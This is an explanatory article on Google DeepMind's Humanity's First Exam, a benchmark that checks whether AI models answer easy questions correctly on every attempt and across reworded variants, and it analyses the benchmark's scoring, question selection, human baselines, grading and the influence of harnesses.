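# How Humanity's First Exam measures the consistency of AI answers

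## What the exam is and what it was built to detect

Humanity's First Exam is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, launched it on November 24, 2026. People find the questions easy, and the exam measures whether a model gets them right every time. One public question comes with a picture of coffee mugs: "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. Models from several companies get it wrong, according to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the technical report DeepMind published with the test.

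To earn credit for a question on Humanity's First Exam, a model has to answer it correctly on four separate attempts, then do the same for three close variants. That makes 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), and a single wrong one forfeits the credit for the whole group.

The exam consists of 544 prompts, each a question for a model, written as text alone or as text with an image. The prompts cover 20 subcategories of elementary skill, including counting objects, identifying colors, simple arithmetic and following formatting instructions. They come in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question (the seed prompt) and three variants. An image accompanies 316 of the prompts, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The leaderboard is on Kaggle,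 a Google-owned website for machine-learning competitions, where anyone can also read 112 of the prompts. DeepMind keeps the other 432 private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. Kaggle is also running a contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of merchandise as the prize, until December 15.

### Why a model can give two answers to one question

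Asking a model the same question four times is useful because its replies can differ. They differ mainly because of how a language model writes. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then typically picks the next token by a weighted random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, explains that one draw can matter so much because the chosen token joins the text from which the model computes all the later ones, so a small early difference can grow.

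In the mug example, suppose a model works through the picture in writing before it answers, and comes to a mug with a faint wisp above it. If the model gives "steam" a probability of 80% and "no steam" 20%, it will write "no steam" in about one attempt in five, and those attempts may well end in a different total, even though the model and the picture are the same every time.

Developers can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature, a number that controls how freely the decoder departs from the most likely token, to zero. The decoder then always takes the most likely token, but answers from commercial services still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines traced most of this remaining variation to server traffic. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, which is larger or smaller depending on how busy the server is. Batch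 size can change the order in which the chips add up long lists of numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round at each step. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts the hundred billion billion returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it does the subtraction before adding the 0.1.

In a working model, the resulting shifts in probability are mostly too small to notice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several models on several kinds of chip, found a negligible effect on tokens whose probability was close to 0 or 1, and a significant one in the range from 0.2 to 0.8. So the random draw and the server's workload both affect answers mainly when the model doesn't strongly favor one token. A model that put nearly all its probability on the right count would answer "4" almost regardless of either. Inconsistent answers to an easy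 question therefore mostly reflect the model's own probabilities, even though chance determines which attempts are wrong.

The exam's format leaves few other explanations for variation in the answers. Hydari and Iqbal list many more sources of variation in AI systems that use tools, such as changing web pages, updated databases and stored memories of earlier conversations that alter what the model reads. Kelly and colleagues kept these out by restricting the exam to single questions, each with a single reply. Faisal adds that the models had no web search, no ability to run code and no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally places before the user's question).

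### The ceiling and the floor

One independent attempt by a model at one prompt is a rollout. Suppose a model makes four rollouts on the mug prompt and answers 4, 4, 5 and 4, three right and one wrong. There is more than one reasonable way to score that:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are correct, which is ordinary average accuracy. Here it is 75%.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, where k is whatever number of attempts the tester chooses. With k set to four, this model succeeds.
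- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct. With k set to four, this model fails.

Pass@k and pass^k have similar names, but as the number of attempts grows, a model's pass@k score can only rise or stay the same, while its pass^k score can only fall or stay the same. Pass^k is the stricter and newer measure. Kelly and colleagues took it from 2024 work by Yao and colleagues on AI agents for customer service, where a company needs its agent to handle refunds correctly every time.

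The exam is based on the distinction between a model's capability ceiling, which is what it can do on at least one attempt, and its reliability floor, which is what it does on every attempt. The model above counts the steamless mugs correctly on some attempts but not all, so this task is within its ceiling but not part of its floor.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks show how well models can do but hide how badly they can do, because they report pass@1 or pass@k on ever more specialized tasks. This is clearly true of pass@k, which counts a prompt as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 does count failures, but as an average it hides how they are spread across prompts. A model that scores 75% could always get the same three-quarters of the prompts right and always fail the rest, or it could get every prompt right three times in four. Users can learn which prompts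 to avoid with the first model, but they can't fully trust the second with any prompt.

The report also makes the bolder claim that the failures on elementary tasks are a byproduct of how researchers design evaluations. Presumably, developers improve what they measure, and nobody was measuring these failures. That is plausible, but the exam can't confirm this explanation because it can only show that the failures exist and how often they occur.

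Inconsistency is a practical concern. People get confused and frustrated when a model does a task one day and fails at it the next, and some work, such as an automated process that nobody monitors, is only worth giving to a model that will complete it without a mistake. Rojas points out that small error rates add up quickly. The five best models on the exam are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If a model got each step of a job right 97% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would fail a 23-step job slightly more often than it completed one.

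Some earlier benchmarks repeat the same question, and others reword a question to see whether the answer changes. Kelly and colleagues know of none that does both for elementary tasks in text and images, and that combination is their main claim to novelty.

### Jagged ability

People had noticed that very capable AI systems can fail at trivial tasks before the exam existed. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks but made their answers worse on another that seemed about as hard. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Kaggle used Karpathy's phrase when it announced the exam.

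AI models have since become much better at mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By contrast, Rojas reports that miscounted objects made up 23% of all the wrong answers models gave on the exam.

Some of this jaggedness is another form of the gap between ceiling and floor. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI needed only one argument that a proof-checking program would accept, and the failed attempts used up only computing time. Someone who asks a chatbot to count mugs usually asks once, with no checker to throw out bad answers. So, regardless of difficulty, a research proof can tolerate many more failures than a mug count. This difference can't fully explain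 the jaggedness, though, because the failures aren't spread evenly over easy tasks. Mistakes of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers.

### The exam it is named after

The name Humanity's First Exam is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of about 2,500 expert-level questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version published in *Nature* (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors, 2026), explains that models were scoring above 90% on popular tests, which left little room to measure progress. The organizers responded by making the questions harder. Academics contributed problems at graduate level and above, in fields from mathematics to the humanities, and the organizers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer.

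The first scores were low. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1, 8%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with the help of tools. The tools give the newer model some advantage in this comparison, but they don't come close to explaining the increase.

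Both exams chose their questions using the failures of earlier models. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam wanted questions that models could not answer. For Humanity's First Exam, DeepMind's team kept an easy question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, even if that model usually got it right. This rule finds easy questions on which models may be unreliable, even when they can answer much harder ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has almost the same score on both exams, with 73.7% on the main measure of Humanity's First Exam, but the match is a coincidence. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam is the share of expert questions it answered correctly, while its score on Humanity's First Exam is the share of easy question families in which it never made a mistake.

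### What DeepMind set out to learn

Kelly and colleagues set out to answer three questions. The first was how often today's leading models fail at tasks where people would expect perfection, and whether smaller, cheaper models fail much more often than large ones.

The most important thing Humanity's First Exam measures is how far the floor lies below the ceiling. A model that never gets a prompt right presumably lacks the ability, while one that gets it right on some attempts seems to have the ability but apply it unevenly, which calls for a different fix. This inference is weaker for prompts that are easier to guess. A model that picked at random among five plausible numbers of mugs would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, so its pass@4 score would make it look as if it can often count.

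Kelly and colleagues also examined where the failures cluster and what reduces them. They compared categories of task, compared images with plain text, and checked whether the prompts that models fail on are also the ones people find harder. They then varied test-time reasoning, the extra computation a model spends on a question before answering, to see how much of the gap it would close. It helped far less with images than with text and symbols.

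## How the easy questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues at DeepMind started with mistakes that people had found funny, collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit in which users showed newly released models failing at elementary tasks. The posts covered five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, basic arithmetic and counting, constraint adherence (obeying a rule such as "use no commas") and false-premise questions. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as a request for the date of a war that never happened. The team left out image-generation mistakes because it wanted text answers that it could mark objectively as right or wrong.

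The team then expanded the collection to a pilot set of 500 prompts from social media, public lists of model failures and elementary-level reasoning exams. The five areas proved too coarse in the pilot, because one prompt often required several skills. So the team labeled the pilot prompts with the specific abilities they required and grouped similar ones, which produced the 23 narrow skills that serve as the exam's subcategories.

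Starting from viral posts favors surprising mistakes, which aren't necessarily common or harmful. A model that gets a date slightly wrong when it summarizes a letter may do more damage than one that miscounts mugs, but hardly anyone would post about the date. The subcategories mainly cover the elementary mistakes people noticed, and there may be others that nobody thought worth sharing. The questions from reasoning exams presumably correct for this a little.

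### What a seed prompt had to do

Kelly and colleagues wrote new seed prompts for each subcategory instead of reusing the famous ones. A famous mistake can end up in the text that developers train later models on, and a model can learn the answer without learning the skill. It might answer correctly that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and still get other decimal comparisons wrong.

A candidate seed had to meet three requirements:

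- It tests one skill only, so that a wrong answer points to a particular weakness.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five, called the calibration panel, were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team ran these tests in May and June 2026.
- Reviewers give it all three of the tags Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. Simplicity means that the task and the mistake are easy to explain. Relatability means that people can solve it with common sense or by looking, without expertise. Shock Value means that a leading model's failure would seem absurd next to what it can otherwise do.

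The requirement that each question test a single skill is hard to meet. One public prompt, filed under Color Identification, shows a neon sign and asks for "the color of the third letter of each word", in order, separated by semicolons. A model has to read the words, find the third letter of each, name five colors and follow a formatting rule. The prompt is narrower than most things people ask chatbots, but a wrong color in the answer doesn't by itself show whether the model misjudged the color or looked at the wrong letter.

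Kelly and colleagues call the three tags "virality criteria". Shock Value is the oddest of them for a test, because it depends on what the audience expects as much as on the task. It would rule out an easy task that everyone already expects chatbots to fail. But it also makes the results easy to understand, because anyone can look at a failed prompt and see that something is wrong.

### From 321 seeds to 136 families

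Of the 321 seeds that met all the requirements, only 136 became families in the finished exam. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters correctly answered each seed in the final set, so the team probably dropped some of the others because fewer than three raters got them right.

This check is unlikely to account for all 185 missing seeds. If people got a typical seed right 80% of the time, 82% of the seeds would pass. For the check to cut 321 seeds to 136 by itself, raters would have to get a typical seed right only about 57% of the time, a low rate for seeds that reviewers had already tagged as easy for people to solve. Other seeds may have dropped out because they were hard to turn into three good variants, or because the team wanted a certain balance of subjects.

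How to interpret the scores depends on why questions were dropped. Removing ambiguous questions makes an exam fairer, while removing questions that newer models had stopped getting wrong would make it harder and lower every score.

Three of the 23 subcategories ended up with no families at all. One of these is analogical reasoning, which had at least one seed among the 321. The sizes of the others vary widely, as these examples show:

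| Subcategory | What the model has to do | Families | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint Satisfaction | Follow strict prohibitions or formatting rules that go against its usual way of writing | 13 | 52 |
| Algorithmic and Symbolic Execution | Manipulate symbols strictly by rule, ignoring what they mean | 8 | 32 |
| Commonsense and Physical Reasoning | Apply basic physics, such as gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist | 4 | 16 |
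| General Arithmetic and Calculation | Do simple sums with whole numbers and money | 3 | 12 |
| Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning | Work out causes, effects and what would have happened otherwise | 2 | 8 |
| Analogical Reasoning | See that A is to B as C is to D | 0 | 0 |

The main score is a share of families, so Constraint Satisfaction counts six and a half times as much as Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning, though neither skill is that much more important than the other. The mix probably partly reflects where the panel models were weak in mid-2026. Leading models now rarely get simple sums wrong, so arithmetic seeds would have been less likely to qualify, which may be why there are only three arithmetic families.

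Images have the largest influence on the mix. According to Rojas, 79 families (316 prompts) come with images and 57 families (228 prompts) are text only. Image prompts make up 58% of the exam, so they would produce about 58% of the mistakes even if models handled images and text equally well. Mistakes of visual perception are 73% of the wrong answers. If they all happened on image prompts, models went wrong about twice as often on an image prompt as on a text prompt, or slightly more. So models are worse with images, but by less than a split of 73% to 27% suggests.

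### Whether the questions are easy for people

Kelly and colleagues describe the tasks as ones that "a majority of humans can complete". The human check fits this modest standard. Faisal reports that each final seed received at least three correct answers from four raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

If the 90.8% average comes from those same ratings, 494 answers were right and 50 were wrong, out of 544 from four raters on each of 136 seeds (the match with the number of prompts is a coincidence). No seed in the final set had more than one wrong answer, so all four raters agreed with the official answer on 86 seeds, and one of the four got it wrong on the other 50, more than a third of the set.

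The true human average may be somewhat lower, because a seed question was kept only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. A question that people get right only 70% of the time still has a 65% chance of passing, and if it passes, it goes into the average as 75% or 100%.

The best models do better than the human raters on a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got 97.8% of prompts right, compared with 90.8% for the raters. The comparison isn't exact, because the human figure covers only the seeds while the model's covers the variants too. But the team favored people by keeping questions that people got right and models got wrong, and Astra still scored higher. "Easy for people" therefore means that nearly any adult knows how to do the task and that a mistake would be a slip, not that people make fewer mistakes on these questions than the best models do.

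That makes the contrast between people and models less stark than press coverage suggests. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) writes of models failing questions that a child could answer. A child might well be able to, but four raters couldn't get through more than a third of the seeds without one of them making a mistake. A person who miscounts mugs once can still count, and the same may be true of a model. The raters also had a much lighter task than the models, which have to be right 16 times to earn credit for a family.

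Faisal calls the raters independent, but doesn't say who they were, how much time they had or whether they saw the variants. Each of these could affect how to interpret the 90.8% figure. If the raters were paid online workers hurrying through a long list, they would make careless mistakes that a motivated person would not, and the figure would understate how easy the questions are. Colleagues of the designers might do better than the general public.

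Whether the raters saw the variants matters most, because variants make up 408 of the 544 prompts. Changing a seed's wording or layout can introduce an ambiguity. In the mug question, for example, the answer depends on which mugs count as in the "forefront", so a variant with a mug halfway back might have two defensible answers.

The check shows that the questions are easy and also protects against wrong official answers, a particular danger when designers look for questions that models fail. If the official answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question is almost certain to qualify. Agreement from three of four people makes such an error unlikely for a seed.

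The scores limit how many of the variants could have wrong official answers. Astra gave the official answer 97.8% of the time, and it would hardly ever do that on a prompt whose official answer was wrong, so at most about 12 of the 544 prompts could have a wrong one. That is too few to change most models' scores much, but it could explain much of Astra's shortfall from a perfect score.

### What choosing by failure does to the scores

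Five panel models with four attempts each make 20 attempts per candidate, and one error among the 20 is enough. Suppose that every panel model has the same chance, p, of getting a certain question right, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that the question qualifies is then 1 − p^20:

| Chance of a correct answer on one attempt | Chance that the question qualifies |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% |
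| 99% | 18% |
| 98% | 33% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 90% | 88% |

Questions that models almost always get right can therefore enter the exam, but they do so much less often than questions that models get wrong more often. This selection raises the average error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 easy questions, and models get 900 of them right 99.9% of the time and the other 100 right 90% of the time. Across all 1,000, models make mistakes in about 1.1% of their answers. The panel test keeps about 18 of the 900 questions and about 88 of the 100. On the remaining questions, the same models make mistakes in 8.3% of their answers.

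The panel models weren't equally good. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a light, cheap model, and its errors may be the reason a large share of the questions were included. If it got a question right 90% of the time and the other four models each got it right 99.5% of the time, Flash-Lite would have a 34% chance of making at least one error in its four attempts, while the other four together would have an 8% chance in their 16. Many of the questions may therefore have been hard only for a small model from the spring, which may be one reason most of the exam is easy for the best current models.

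Some seeds must also have qualified by chance, when a model made a rare mistake. This does little harm because the scores come from new attempts, in which a question that models get right 98% of the time will produce a mistake only about once in 50 attempts. But new attempts don't fix the main problem, which is that the exam contains far more troublesome questions than a random sample of easy ones would.

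For this reason the scores don't estimate how often a model gets everyday questions wrong. Rojas reads them that way in the December article, writing that even the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong. That figure comes from the 7.6% of families, each made up of 16 answers, in which Astra made at least one mistake. Astra got 2.2% of individual answers wrong, or about one in 45. Even that rate is probably too high for similar easy questions that nobody had picked for causing errors. It is also a poor guide to how often models make mistakes in what people mostly use chatbots for, which includes plenty of harder work.

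Kelly and colleagues filtered the questions to remove what they call "already-saturated tasks". A question that every model always answers correctly costs money to run but doesn't help show which model is more reliable. If DeepMind had added another 136 families that no model ever got wrong, Astra's main score would have risen from 92.4% to 96.2%, and the weakest model's from 18.6% to 59.3%. All 18 models would have stayed in the same order, but the differences between their scores would have been half as large.

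This is a good argument for filtering, but it also implies that a score means little by itself, because DeepMind could have produced almost any score by changing how many trivial questions it included. The scores are useful for comparing models with one another, or one company's models over time, as long as the questions stay the same.

Humanity's Last Exam has the same limitation in a stronger form, because it included only questions that leading models had failed. According to the University of Sydney, this selection is why the exam's first results looked so different from those of other benchmarks.

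Researchers had criticized this kind of selection well before either exam. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that test sets built around the failures of current models guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities the tests are meant to measure. They worried that such a test leaves out skills that models have already mastered, even if those skills are essential to the task. The three arithmetic families and the empty analogy subcategory may be examples of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on whether language-model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends that designers make their datasets representative of the task.

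The criticism would be serious if the exam were meant to survey how well models handle elementary tasks, because its questions would be a badly skewed sample. But the exam works as intended as a way to find easy questions that models still answer unreliably. A representative sample would be inefficient for this purpose, because if models fail one easy question in a thousand, 136 questions chosen at random would most likely include none that they fail.

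### Whether the panel tilts the ranking

The panel had two Gemini models, two Claude models and one GPT model, so Google's and Anthropic's models each had eight attempts at every candidate question, while OpenAI's had four. If only Gemini models got a question wrong, and did so 10% of the time, it would have a 57% chance of qualifying. If only GPT models got it wrong at that rate, the chance would be 34%. The exam should therefore contain more questions that expose weaknesses specific to Gemini or Claude than questions that expose weaknesses specific to GPT. This favors OpenAI to the extent that new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses.

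There is some evidence for such effects. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm to remove the examples that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model, and repeated this with 18 different adversaries. Stronger adversaries left harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models became unstable and depended heavily on the choice of adversary. In smaller experiments, questions that people had written to fool a particular model lowered that model's scores more than other models'. The algorithm also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed, which is another reason to care about the 50 seeds that one rater got wrong.

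DeepMind's filter is much milder. One error in 20 attempts was enough for a question to qualify, and the panel models are older than the leading models DeepMind later ranked. So the tilt should be smaller than in those experiments, but it may not be zero.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol ranked first and second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third. A tilt toward OpenAI would produce this order, but so would OpenAI's models being more reliable. Google had good reason to avoid a panel that hurt its own models, so the imbalance is unlikely to be deliberate.

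Some of the differences between models are small enough that a slight bias in the panel's choice of questions could matter. On single attempts, Sol was right 97.3% of the time and Neon 96.8%, a difference of about three prompts out of 544. Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship, are about 16 families apart on the main score, which is a lot for such a bias to explain. The number of panel models from each company also can't explain why Carbon scored 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 only 73.7%, since Google and Anthropic had two each.

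If DeepMind kept the results of the panel's attempts, it could test whether the panel's makeup biased the ranking. It could rank the models again using only the families whose seeds GPT-5.5 got wrong, and then using only those whose seeds a Gemini or Claude model got wrong. If Astra led on both sets, the panel's makeup would not explain its lead.

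## How variants and repeated trials work

The exam's variants and its repeated attempts catch different kinds of mistake.

### Two kinds of inconsistency

Kelly and colleagues have two things in mind when they call a model inconsistent. It may answer the identical prompt correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, or it may always get one prompt right and yet fail a very similar one. Suppose two models take the same family, with four attempts at each prompt:

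| | Seed | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 16 |
| Model with a blind spot | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 16 |

Both models have an average accuracy of 75%, and neither earns credit for the family. The erratic model does equally well on every version of the question, so only repeating a prompt reveals its problem. The model with a blind spot gets the same result each time a prompt is repeated. Perhaps Variant 2 contains a slanted letter that it always misreads.

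A test with only repeats or only variants could miss one of these problems. If a tester asked only the seed four times, the model with a blind spot would look perfect. If the tester asked each of the four prompts once, the erratic model would get all four right about 32% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero would make the erratic model far steadier, but the other model would still misread the slanted letter.

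The two problems also call for different precautions. Someone who asks the erratic model five times and takes the majority answer will be right about 90% of the time, up from 75%. A model with the blind spot will be wrong all five times, and if its answers agree, the user has more reason to trust the mistake. Rewording the question or taking another photo might help, but the user would first need a reason to doubt the answer.

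The exam's main score treats both problems alike, so a failed family doesn't show which one a model has. The model's separate answers to each prompt can be used to identify the problem, at least roughly.

### What a variant changes

According to Faisal, the variants change a seed's wording, objects or layout but keep its underlying logic. In the mug question, for example, a wording change might ask how many of the front mugs have gone cold. An object change might replace the mugs with candles, some of them unlit, and a layout change might move the mugs or add another. The right answer can differ between versions, but the method is still to find the objects in front, check each one and count those without steam or a flame.

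The neon-sign question is about the color of each word's third letter, and the correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". A variant could use a different sign or letter and still require the same steps. A model that identified every color correctly but listed blue only once would get the question wrong.

Variants with the same logic can differ in difficulty. If a model identifies the color of any one letter correctly 99% of the time, it will get a complete list right 95% of the time for a sign with five words, but only 92% of the time for a sign with eight.

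A model can fail a family because of one hard variant. If a model has a 99.5% chance of answering each of the four prompts correctly, it has a 92% chance of getting all 16 answers right. If its chance on one of the variants is 90% instead, its chance of getting all 16 right falls to 62%.

Whether this is a flaw depends on why the variant is harder. If people also find it harder, because the sign is longer or the picture is blurry, it is misleading to call the model inconsistent for failing a more difficult question. If people find all four prompts equally easy, the model has the kind of weakness the exam is supposed to find. Human accuracy on each variant would show which is the case, but the 90.8% average that Faisal reports is for the seeds.

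The models' results could also show how good the seeds are. Kelly and colleagues required at least one panel model to fail each seed, but a model might fail because of something odd about one picture. In that case, models should do noticeably better on the seed's variants. If they do about as badly on the variants, they are probably weak at the skill the seed tests.

### Earlier tests that used variants

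Researchers first used variants mainly to find out whether models could solve math problems or had seen the answers in training. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024), Srivastava and colleagues rewrote problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, as small programs that could produce new versions with different numbers, so a memorized answer was useless. Leading models that did well on the original problems were 58% to 80% less accurate on the new versions. The researchers expected better prompting to narrow the gap.

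Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did something similar with easier problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers, though hardly at all for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested.

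The same model could also do noticeably better on one version of the test than on another. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, got about 80% of the problems right, but its scores on the best and worst versions differed by more than 12 percentage points. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, so it doesn't show that the model is sensitive to trivial changes. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart.

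Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops, of up to 65%, when they added a sentence that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. These drops are stronger evidence of a real weakness, but the added sentence also changes the task, because solving the problem now requires recognizing that a detail is irrelevant. Variants in Humanity's First Exam are supposed to keep the task the same.

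Kelly and colleagues cite both studies, and a 2026 study by Luo and colleagues, as earlier tests of whether a model can handle variants of a question. Their exam adds repeated attempts at every version. If a model tries each version only once, solving one and failing another, a tester can't tell whether the second version is harder for the model or the model was unlucky. Four failures in four attempts at the second version would make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

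Variants also have a different purpose in the new exam. DeepMind's team wrote new seeds, so the first models to take the exam could not have memorized the answers to them. When one of these models passes a seed but fails its variants, the changes themselves probably caused the failure.

### What happens in a trial

In each trial, a model receives one prompt and gives one reply. It can't ask for clarification, such as what "forefront" means, and it isn't told to look again. Faisal reports that DeepMind collected six replies to each prompt, for a total of 3,264 from each model and 58,752 from all 18. The main score requires only four correct replies to a prompt, but the two extra replies give a steadier estimate of how likely a model is to get four right.

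Rojas reports that the evaluations ran in containers (sealed-off software environments) without internet access. The models had no system prompt, which could have contained advice such as an instruction to count everything twice, so the exam measures how carefully a model works without being told to be careful. This is a sensible choice for comparing models, but people mostly use chatbots with a system prompt and often tools, and those products may do better or worse than the bare model.

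DeepMind also had to choose how much test-time reasoning each model would do. According to Rojas, the 18 models ran under specific reasoning settings, and a model's score depends on how much computation it uses for each answer. Each score therefore applies to a model at a particular setting. A company could move the same model up the leaderboard by letting it reason for longer, and a customer who chooses a faster, cheaper setting may get less reliable answers than the leaderboard suggests.

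### Marking the answers

Answers such as a number or a list of colors avoid the disagreements that come with grading essays, but graders still have to decide how strict to be. On the neon-sign question, a model might call the last two letters "light blue", or put commas between the colors when the prompt asks for semicolons. A strict grader would reject both answers, but one lenient enough to accept them might also accept an answer that ignores an instruction the question was meant to test.

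Grading decisions matter more here than on most tests because one rejected answer can make a model fail the whole family. If a grader randomly rejected one in 200 correct answers, a model that never made a mistake would fail about 8% of families. That is close to the 7.6% that GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, failed.

Mistakes that reject correct answers would probably be concentrated on a few awkward prompts, so they would spoil fewer families than if they were spread evenly, but the same ones for many models. Accepting wrong answers would have little effect on a strong model's score because strong models give few wrong answers.

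### Why the models get no tools

Kelly and colleagues left tools out so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it, which developers call a harness. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what the model remembers between requests, and how it handles a long conversation.

A harness can change a score enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, the test's organizers tried GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one that leads Humanity's First Exam, in two harnesses. In the organizers' standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other harness, which Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes to OpenAI, preserved the model's reasoning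 between requests and compressed long conversations. The scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The same model's best score was 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the other. Its best run also cost less in OpenAI's harness, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Constantin reports that the model still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to "none".

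Differences like these can make comparisons between models misleading. Constantin describes news coverage, including an article in the same publication, that compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol had played in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but much of the apparent gap came from the different harnesses.

The example supports DeepMind's decision to exclude tools, but it doesn't show how much tools would change the exam's results. OpenAI's harness helped a model remember what it had worked out over a long game, whereas the exam takes one reply per question, so a model has no earlier work to remember. Code and image tools would be more relevant. Once a model had read the sign, it could use a program to pick the third letter of each word without error, and it could enlarge part of a photo to check for steam.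 Tools would probably prevent some of the mistakes the exam records, though a model would have to realize it needed them.

Because it leaves out the harness, the exam covers only part of what people mean by a reliable AI system. Kelly and colleagues say that reliability matters just as much for agents, which use tools and work through many steps. Results without a harness can also still depend on reasoning effort. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness, so even a comparison without tools needs to take effort into account.

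### Private and public prompts

DeepMind chose the 112 public prompts as a stratified sample, so they should reflect the mix of prompts in the whole exam. Faisal reports that their license lets anyone reuse them with credit.

Keeping the other 432 private protects the scores from contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training text. Developers may include the questions by accident when they collect huge amounts of text from the web, or a company may include them deliberately to improve its ranking. Humanity's First Exam has a fixed set of questions, so a leaked one loses much of its value. Leaks do less damage when programs can keep producing new questions, as those written by Srivastava and colleagues can.

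The public prompts still count toward the main score, which Rojas says covers all 544. If DeepMind published whole families, 28 of the 136 are public. Training Claude Fable 5.2 to answer all of those perfectly would raise its score from 73.7% to about 79%, close to Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5%. This estimate assumes that Fable currently does equally well on public and private families.

DeepMind could look for this by comparing a model's results on public and private families, but 28 families are too few to reveal a small advantage. A model that passes 80% of families overall could easily pass 65% to 95% of the public ones by chance.

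To test a rival's model, DeepMind has to send the private prompts to the rival's servers, unless the rival lets DeepMind run the model on DeepMind's own computers. The rival could, in principle, keep the prompts. Google is in an even better position to misuse the questions, because its employees wrote them. The results give no sign that it did, since two OpenAI models beat Google's best one, but competitors have to trust Google to keep the questions away from the people who train Gemini.

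*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a DeepMind trial of tests inside cryptographically secure environments. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, and that the design protects both the confidential questions and the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A similar arrangement could let DeepMind test a rival's model without revealing the private prompts to the rival, if the rival agreed to run its model in the secure environment.

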